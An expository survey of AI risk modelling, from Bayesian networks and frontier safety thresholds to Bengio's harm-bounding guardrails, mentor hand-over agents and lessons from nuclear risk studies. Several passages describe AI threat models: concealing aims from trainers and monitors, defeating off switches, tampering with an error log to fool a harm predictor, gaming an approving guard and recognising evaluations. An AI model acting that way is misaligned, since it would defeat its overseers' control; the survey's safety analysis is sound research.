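Developers of the most advanced models have published thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. According to Jackson and colleagues, most of these describe what a model can do, often in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. A few are more specific. The company Magic mentions a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that one framework, which uses "High" and "Critical" levels, gives minimal detail on how the developer determines probability and severity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling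 in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output.

Jackson and colleagues propose calculating that output with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts. Arrows run from each fact to those that depend on it, and each fact has a table of probabilities. New evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

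Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 5 per cent chance that AI-assisted fraud causes more than $1 billion of damage in a year. Before testing, analysts think there is a 25 per cent chance that a new model can run a fraud campaign by itself. A model with this ability passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and a model without it passes 30 per cent of the time. The chance of damage above $1 billion also depends on the banks:

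| | Good defences | Poor defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the ability | 4% | 16% |
| Model lacks the ability | 1% | 3% |

If good and poor defences are equally likely, the average is 10 per cent with the ability and 2 per cent without it. Before the test, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4 per cent, which is acceptable. If the model passes, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that it has the ability to

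(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.5

and the risk rises to 6 per cent, above the limit. If the regulator can then make sure that the banks have good defences, the risk falls to 2.5 per cent. A benchmark threshold alone could not show that better defences would make the release acceptable.

The regulator's limit applies to the total risk. If the risk would be 2 per cent both with a model that lacks the ability and with no model at all, then the tested model's contribution after the test is 4 percentage points. Where defences were poor, a strict limit on the total, such as 2 per cent, would block even a model without the ability, while a limit on the contribution would allow it.

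Jackson and colleagues use phishing, the theft of information through deceptive messages, as their case study and deliberately propose no definitive threshold. The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks and start from a benchmark score, so their results are the closest thing to a published calculation of this kind.

A fact in a network that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, which few experts could fill in sensibly. A standard network also can't contain loops. It can include the banks' present defences, but it needs a separate copy for each period to show how attackers respond to new defences and how banks respond in turn.

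### What the law asks for

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating and modelling systemic risks. The modelling commitment, in Measure 3.3, applies to models that the AI Act classifies as carrying systemic risk. The code covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its "state of the art" requirement doesn't specify whether to use bands, simulations or a Bayesian network.

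California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish risk assessments and mitigation plans. Jackson and colleagues, in their report on an expert workshop, summarise the law's definition of catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both figures fall in the second level, "tragic", of the six-level scale by Wisakanto and colleagues.

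This definition gives a severity but no probability. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour gives both, so a regulator can compare an estimate with it. "Contribute" is also ambiguous. In the example of the two equally helpful models, both contribute if the word means playing a part in the attacks, but neither does if it means making a difference on its own.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which regulators would set the tolerable level of risk in advance, developers would have to model their risks, and independent experts would audit those risk models. In all five industries they studied, from nuclear power to finance, companies combine probabilities with guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Current AI models are too opaque for such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues also call for research into AI whose safety developers can prove.

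### Questions from the expert workshop

The workshop brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues published its findings in September 2026, comparing the SaferAI and Bayesian-network methods but leaving most of the choices between them open.

As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, often without anyone noticing, data on attacks without AI become scarce, and analysts lose the baseline they need to calculate the risk AI adds. Experiments can partly replace this baseline. For example, researchers can give some novice volunteers access to a model and compare their results with those of a group without access. Such a trial can test one or two factors in a risk model, such as the chance of completing a step, but it cannot measure how many people would attempt the attack.

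Another problem is that a model of nine scenarios leaves out all the others, so its total is likely to be too low even if the estimate for each scenario is right. The participants concluded that many current methods may effectively give lower bounds. Lower bounds are good enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator checking whether the risk is below a threshold needs an upper bound. Adding detail may not help, because a larger model requires more estimates from the same limited data.

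Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, which the participants thought was rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. If the strength of a link is a guess, including it can add more uncertainty than it removes.

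The participants could not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred updating it when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI, to updating it at fixed dates. They also found no standard way to validate a model, because the catastrophes it covers have not happened. Analysts can instead check whether small changes in the inputs overturn the conclusions, or build several models with different assumptions. Even if two models give different estimates of the yearly damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both.

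Some participants supported using language models as substitute experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive. One objection is that the AI making the estimates is the same kind of system as the AI under assessment, and a more capable one might bias its answers. Participants also wanted one organisation to build a risk model and another to audit it, and suggested sharing the model's general structure widely while keeping sensitive details for trusted bodies. They proposed legal protection for people who disclose a dangerous scenario before anyone has a remedy, since the threat of a lawsuit discourages disclosure.

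### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 applies these methods to a much larger question and arrives at a remarkably precise answer. It puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. The study uses a bowtie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, an event tree on the right and the top event in the middle. Each of six threats has a starting probability, and each threat leads to the top event only if all the barriers in its way fail. The most likely values are:

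| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that the barriers fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 1.6% |
| AI accumulates power and resources | 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 | 2.0% |
| AI conceals its real aims | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switches | 0.14 | 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 2.2% |
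| People turn an obedient AI into a weapon | 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.5% |

The results add up to 12.4 per cent before rounding. The published figure is slightly higher because the study gives each input a range, and several ranges extend further up than down.

The inputs are judgements based on books, surveys and reports, and according to the study's notes, many of the numbers do not appear in any source. For instance, the median expert in one survey gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by about 2060, and the study treats this as "implying" a starting probability of 15 per cent for the self-improvement threat. The 60 per cent failure rate for containment rests partly on role-playing games in which one person, acting as an AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. These may be reasonable guesses, but a different analyst could easily have chosen 5 or 40 per cent.

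The interval is narrow because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so in almost every run some are high, others are low, and their effects largely cancel out. But many of the inputs should move together. For example, "scalable alignment techniques", meaning methods that keep an AI's aims in line with human ones as it becomes more capable, are a barrier against three of the threats. The simulation draws a separate value for each threat, but if the techniques turn out to be poor, they will be poor against all three. In the extreme case where all the inputs rise and fall together, the study's ranges give a 90 per cent interval of about 6 to 24 per cent. In the study's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities to the ends of their ranges takes the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, well outside the published interval.

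The study also assumes that the barriers against each threat fail independently, which affects both the central estimate and the interval. An AI that can conceal its aims from its trainers may also be able to conceal them from a monitor. If the barriers against each threat always failed together, as often as the most reliable one fails alone, the same most likely values would give 38 per cent. Neither figure accounts for threats the study left out or for starting probabilities outside their ranges.

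The study also misreads a second result, which makes it look reassuring. It gives the expected severity after a loss of control as 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, and concludes that safeguards would limit the harm in most scenarios. But its formula for that figure already factors in the chance that control is never lost. Without this factor, the severities weighted by their probabilities add up to about 14, which exceeds the scale because several of the six consequences can occur together. On the same inputs, a loss of control has a 23 per cent chance of leading to the marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction of humanity, so the overall chance is about 3 per cent.

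The study reports that its estimate agrees with surveys of experts, which mostly put the risk between 5 and 14 per cent. This is weak support because the same surveys and some of the same authors supplied the inputs. One of the study's main sources gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for loss of control over superintelligent AI. That disagreement between experts is a large part of the real uncertainty, and the study's interval, which is three percentage points wide, leaves out almost all of it.

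## Computing a bound on harm before each action

The methods so far estimate risk in advance, for a component's working life or for a year of attacks. Another approach is to assess each action when the AI proposes it. A separate predictor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action breaks a safety rule, and software refuses the action if the bound is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) justify this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by arguing that nobody can check a general-purpose system against every input it might receive, but checking one answer to one question may be feasible.

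### World model, specification and verifier

The approach belongs to a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues named "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. Their designs have three parts. A world model describes the effects of actions and can be a probability distribution over several explanations of the data. A safety specification lists the unacceptable states of the world. A verifier checks whether an action or a policy violates the specification.

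The earlier lane-keeping proof is a small example of all three parts: an equation for the car's movement, the rule that the car stays in its lane, and the calculation of every position it could reach. No such equation exists for an agent that manages a company's files, so its world model has to be built largely from data.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan was to show frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

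In November 2025, the programme stopped selecting a team to train specialised models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain most of the necessary skills soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

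Nine teams had meanwhile started on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA let these projects finish but cancelled the larger second phase, which was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has since proved wrong, according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

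By late 2026, the programme was building an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write world models, specifications and machine-checkable proofs. It was also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can prove production software and hardware secure. Proving this security is easier than bounding the harm from an arbitrary action, because the rules of a programming language supply much of the world model. The programme ends in 2027.

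### The worst case among plausible hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues address the harder case, in which many theories about the world are compatible with the data and one is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions can understate the harm, because the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. Using the highest prediction of harm instead guarantees an estimate no lower than the correct one. But among many theories, at least one will nearly always predict disaster, so the method excludes those that the data have made implausible.

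In the mathematical version, each hypothesis τ assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm after every possible action. The predictor starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it on the data *D* by Bayes' theorem to get the posterior, P(τ given *D*). The two main theorems about the posterior both require a list of hypotheses (which may be infinite) that includes the true one with a prior above zero.

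The first theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two hypotheses make identical predictions. The posterior probability of the truth then tends to 1. The predictor picks the hypothesis with the largest product

P(τ given *D*) × P(harm given τ)

and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as its bound. Once the truth has become the most probable hypothesis, the bound is valid. The chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product as the truth and no larger a posterior, so its harm probability must be at least as high. The theorem guarantees that this point comes eventually, but not when, and the data don't reveal whether it has passed.

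An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions influence what it sees next. The second theorem allows for this. The posterior of the truth may then never approach 1, but it seldom falls far: with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior. (The proof uses the same betting argument that limited false alarms in the monitor for barrier certificates.)

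The predictor therefore sets a plausibility threshold α. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(true hypothesis), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm given the true hypothesis) ≤ the highest P(harm given τ) among the hypotheses kept

for every action at every time. To choose α, the analyst has to assume a minimum for the prior of the truth.

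### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder from a company's server, and the software refuses any action with a harm bound above 5 per cent. The predictor considers three hypotheses, with invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that nobody reads the folder on a given day | Chance that deleting it causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
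| An analyst reads it now and then | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2% |
| The payroll program needs it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 90% |

The server log shows no reads for ten days. The payroll hypothesis gives this a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and the analyst hypothesis 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. After updating, the three posteriors are 71.3, 25.6 and 3.1 per cent. The bound then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Bound after 10 quiet days | Bound after 30 quiet days |
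|---|---|---|
| Average of all hypotheses (not a true bound) | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Threshold α = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Threshold α = 0.1 | 2% | 2% |
| Threshold α = 0.01 | 90% | 2% |
| Largest product (first theorem) | 90% | 2% |

After ten days, the lowest threshold still keeps the payroll hypothesis, so the software blocks the deletion of the folder. With either of the higher thresholds, it would allow the deletion. After 30 quiet days, every rule allows it.

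The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the threshold α is lower. If the payroll program does need the folder, the chance that the predictor ever discards that hypothesis is at most α divided by the hypothesis's prior. This bound is 5 per cent for α = 0.01 and 50 per cent for α = 0.1, but for α = 0.5 the theorem guarantees nothing. With α = 0.01, the predictor discards the payroll hypothesis when the first 16 days are all quiet, which would happen 2.8 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true.

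### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the payout. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first, and there are few enough that a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout exceeds a fixed limit. The agent favours arms it expects to pay well, which are also the dangerous ones. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

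With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few pulls and explosions were frequent. At values of α in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the plain average over the hypotheses, sometimes slightly better or worse. The rule from the first theorem was about as cautious as a guard with a very low α, although the data broke the theorem's assumptions.

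The experiment therefore doesn't show that the worst-case rule beats a simple average. It also shows that the guarantee requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, α must be below about one in 20,000 for 95 per cent confidence, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above one in 1,024. In practice, the bound held more often than guaranteed at high values of α, but mostly for the safer pulls. For pulls with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, a high α usually gave a bound that was too low.

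### Missing hypotheses and the meaning of harm

Both theorems fail if the true hypothesis is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example that works like a coin that lands heads half the time, when the predictor's only hypotheses are that heads comes up 40 per cent or 60 per cent of the time. The evidence will forever alternate between favouring one hypothesis and favouring the other. If heads means harm, the predictor will repeatedly assign almost all its probability to the 40 per cent hypothesis and compute a bound below the true 50 per cent.

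One remedy is to list a very broad range of hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a cautious predictor called Scientist AI, which would keep many competing explanations and favour the simpler ones that fit the data. But a longer list leaves less prior probability for each hypothesis, so α has to be lower, which keeps more of the alarming hypotheses under consideration. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong, but they have not yet derived any.

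The predictor also needs a definition of harm. The theorems work for any event that either happens or doesn't. If a safety rule is ambiguous, different hypotheses can encode different readings of it, and the worst-case bound then covers every plausible reading, but someone still has to write the rule. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of harm to a person. In one, a decision harms her if it causes the harm; in the other, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. The choice of definition matters in the earlier sepsis example, where every treatment is risky and so is doing nothing. A fixed limit on the chance of death could block all treatment. Ammann suggests, as an example specification, limiting harm relative to doing nothing, which would avoid this.

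Even a clear definition of harm can fail if the predictor learns about harm from records. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the hypothesis "harm has occurred" from the hypothesis "someone has recorded harm". If an agent deletes the payroll folder and then the error log, that is harm under the first hypothesis but not under the second. A low enough α probably keeps both hypotheses in consideration, and if the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guard can refuse the agent's first attempt. But after one successful attempt, the false record becomes evidence for the second hypothesis.

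### Approximate answers and accumulating risks

Computers can calculate the posterior exactly only for toy problems, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, so more powerful computers could make the guard safer. However, finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than estimating the posterior, and the predictor would have to find that set before every action.

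A network that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong about a few actions, and an agent that searches for actions the guard will approve may find those. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly argues that guards that rely on language models cannot give the guarantees that fixed rules such as access controls can. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats a harm predictor as one layer among several partly independent controls.

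The small risks that the guard permits also add up, although the δ in the second theorem does not, because it covers all times together. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a harm probability of one in a million, would cause harm about once in 100 days. The guard can limit the total risk by adding up the bounds of the actions it has allowed and blocking any action that would take the sum over a set limit. If the limit were 1 per cent for the year, for example, this agent would reach it on the first day.

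### Can the predictor itself be trusted?

A predictor good enough to foresee the effects of any action would be a powerful AI, and it might understate risks to bring about some outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound the probability that training produces such a predictor. In their design, most training text appears as "this person claimed x" instead of as fact, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate it. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The bound is

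P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we sort randomly initialised predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

These two values are invented, and the paper does not measure either factor. It argues that *R* is small because a complicated harmful plan would need many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors are very unlikely to produce. It argues that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours such a plan. The argument does not cover harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause.

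Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they measure safety against the posterior instead of the real world. An honest predictor that has seen no evidence of the payroll program could therefore still approve deleting its folder. The paper specifies requirements for the predictor and leaves the method for converting the training text to future work.

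### Handing over to a mentor

A cautious guard may also refuse harmless actions forever, because some simple hypothesis that fits all the data may still predict disaster. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by giving the agent a mentor (a person or a trusted AI) that can take over. The agent needs no separate harm predictor. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers hypotheses in which they can fall as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the most it could lose by trying something new is therefore much larger than the most it could gain.

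Suppose *L* is 99 and the agent currently earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme would earn 1, but the agent assigns a 1 per cent probability to its earning −99 instead. The new scheme's expected reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, so the agent keeps its current scheme. If the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, the mentor acts. The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn. The probability of a random takeover falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in 100 at step one million.

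Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Harm doesn't have to be defined, because the agent treats anything unprecedented as suspect. But the guarantee covers only the first occurrence, so once a mentor has deleted one folder, it no longer prevents the agent from deleting others. It also doesn't cover events that take a long description to specify. In its standard form, the agent is also a mathematical idealisation that considers every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

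## When the risk model itself is wrong

A calculated probability of harm holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the accident, and let A mean that the argument for the calculated figure is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose it puts that at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it does. The total is then

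10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a safer design would hardly change it unless it also made the accident less likely in the case where the report is wrong.

The correction is smaller for more ordinary risks. The delivery vehicle's fault tree gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per obstacle. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the tree is wrong to treat the detector and guard as independent, and that the guard fails on every obstacle the detector misses. The true figure in that case would be about one in 1,000. Averaging the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, roughly double the calculated figure. Applying the two one-in-1,000 figures above to the crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ that Innes and Ramamoorthy calculated for a simulated brake would multiply it by 200 million.

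The chance of a flaw is hard to measure but not negligible. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. The risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and for an unprecedented accident any estimate may be little more than a guess.

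If the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. For a calculated risk of 30 per cent, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that the reported figure of 10⁻⁹ was right, and only a 10 per cent chance that their estimate of 10⁻⁶ was, the average would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

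### Where the errors come from

Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. An engineer repairing a risk model will find it more useful to ask whether a scenario is missing, the structure is wrong, the inputs are wrong, or the world has changed.

A scenario missing from the risk model adds nothing to the calculated total, however likely it is. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

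A model can also list the right events but combine them wrongly, as in the self-driving car's fault tree that treated satellite navigation as a substitute for every other sensor. The inputs can be wrong too, either because the data are unrepresentative, as TaxiNet's pooled images are for an airport that operates only by day, or because someone makes a simple mistake. Studies cited by Ord and colleagues found that hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Published work on AI risk contains mistakes too, including one that invalidated a bound by Watson and colleagues.

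Finally, an estimate that was right for the system the analysts studied may be wrong for the one in use, for example because a developer has retrained a classifier or a delivery company has started working at dusk.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

For *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) spent a year reviewing the large risk model in Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study*. They could not tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study probably understated common-cause failures, which would make the estimate too low, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would make it too high. The reviewers were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small.

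Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the reactor core, and the result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affected all three, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher, and nothing in the data favoured either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred a pair of bounds to a single number.

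Reviewers who thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen did also found his uncertainty range too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that his estimate of the average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that his error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

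The reviewers agreed that no analyst can list every sequence of events, and that the aim should be to show that the omitted sequences add little risk. Nobody had yet found a new sequence that would double the estimated risk, but some but not all of the reviewers suspected that one would be found.

Six months after the review, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and workers' errors. The accident released little radiation, which had no detectable effect on health.

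Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and enforcement priorities did not reflect this finding. The list of scenarios was useful, but the people who could have acted on it had not done enough.

It is harder to say what the accident implied about the total. Lewis and colleagues cite 659 reactor-years of experience with this general type of reactor. At a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in those 659 reactor-years was about 3 per cent. At one in 4,000, the upper end of the stated range, it was about 15 per cent. A single partial meltdown cannot refute either rate, but it fits the higher one better.

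### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984). As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise his argument in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, some systems will inevitably have accidents because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways operators cannot follow, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Small faults then combine into an accident that nobody had imagined. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest, as did the monitor that blanked the pilots' displays on American Airlines Flight 903.

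If Perrow is right, even a more careful analyst could not fill in all the scenarios missing from a fault tree. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that AI components make such accidents more likely, because a system becomes harder to understand as its AI parts grow more complex and take on more tasks. An early example they give is controllers that adjust their own settings as they run. Such a controller could work well for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, then settle down again. While the machine ran steadily, the controller received too little information to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted until it lost control. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller recovered. Designers could not predict this behaviour, because it appeared only when the controller was running the real machine.

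Software that explains an AI component's decisions might help operators, but a wrong explanation can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy compare a wrong explanation to two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the confusion.

There are two main replies to Perrow. The first comes from researchers who study organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, let the people on the spot make decisions, and hold everyone to the same safety culture. An accident may still be inevitable eventually, but that matters little if the expected wait is much longer than the system's lifetime. The weakness of this reply is that good practice tends to erode after years without an accident. People take shortcuts, and the system may no longer cope when an emergency requires them to work closely together.

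Engineers who build risk models reply that a model can be useful even if its total is wrong. The NRC (1979) took this position in a policy statement two months before the Three Mile Island accident. It no longer considered the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for overall risk reliable, but it told its staff to keep using the methods to compare designs and rank accident sequences. The study had already been useful in a way that did not depend on an accurate total. It had traced the largest contribution to core melts in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which had been dealt with in those reactors by the time Lewis and colleagues wrote.

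This is a good defence of risk models, but comparisons can also fail. An omitted scenario cancels out only if it affects both designs equally. For the delivery vehicle, spray that blinded the detector and the guard at the same time reversed the comparison between the AI and the human driver. A ranking of weak points also leaves out any that are missing from the model.

### Why AI components make it worse

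A reactor's valves do much the same job from year to year, but the inputs to an AI component can shift even when nobody changes the component, as when winter brings more obstacles at dusk. An update can also give a general-purpose model new abilities. The risk model may then have the wrong probabilities and omit scenarios that those abilities make possible. Jackson and colleagues note that such improvements can change the risk suddenly.

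People also use general-purpose models for tasks that the developers never planned. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that this leaves some uncertainty that nobody can meaningfully quantify. To estimate a risk, an analyst has to know what could go wrong, who would be exposed and how vulnerable they are, and all three depend on the use. Even when analysts can foresee a misuse, they may be unable to justify a probability for it. For example, they can easily foresee that someone may trick a model that writes code into writing malware, but before its release they have little basis for estimating how often.

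Test results may also be misleading because models may recognise when they are being evaluated, a concern shared by the experts at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe.

### Varying the model and checking it independently

The easiest remedy is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an assumption and recalculates. It shows which assumptions matter, provided the analyst varies the model's structure as well as its numbers. Changing the control rods' individual failure rate by a tenth would barely have affected the answer, but changing the kind of average changed it 500-fold. The analyst should also vary inputs together when they depend on the same fact. The bowtie study of losing control over AI varied its inputs separately and got a misleadingly narrow interval.

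An analyst who cannot justify a single value can carry an interval through the calculation instead. For the delivery vehicle, suppose that between 0 and 10 per cent of the detector's misses also blind the guard. The collision probability then lies between 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per obstacle. The human driver's figure of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ falls inside this range, so the company cannot yet say which is safer, but it should measure the shared failures next. Zanotti and colleagues list several mathematical methods for this kind of uncertainty. None of them helps with a scenario that is missing from the model, and Lewis and colleagues warn that bounds can be too wide to be useful.

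Independent review can find missing scenarios and mistakes, but only if the reviewers can follow the argument. Lewis and colleagues called the *Reactor Safety Study* "inscrutable" and thought this had made it very difficult to review properly. Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team argue that the system is dangerous while an opposing "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

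Review can miss a flaw for years. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that the argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, although nobody would have been alive to observe any other outcome. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, so the flaw was harmless.

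A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the chance of error. Suppose two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the opening example falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But arguments can have common-cause failures too. If both rely on a premise that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the total is about 10⁻⁷.

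### Near misses and precursors

Analysts can test a risk model against incident records. Ord and colleagues point out that a model which predicts small accidents as well as disasters can be checked against the small accidents. For AI misuse, the records are still poor. Jackson and colleagues report that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources.

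Precursor analysis gets more information from each incident. A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong. The analyst enters the event in the risk model as having happened and calculates the probability that the accident would have followed. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised nuclear safety, describes this method with the example of a broken emergency coolant pump.

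Lewis and colleagues report a real case. During a test, the staff of an American-designed reactor in Germany found that its emergency shutdown system did not work. It was the only such discovery in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault of this kind would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of action when needed was about

(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

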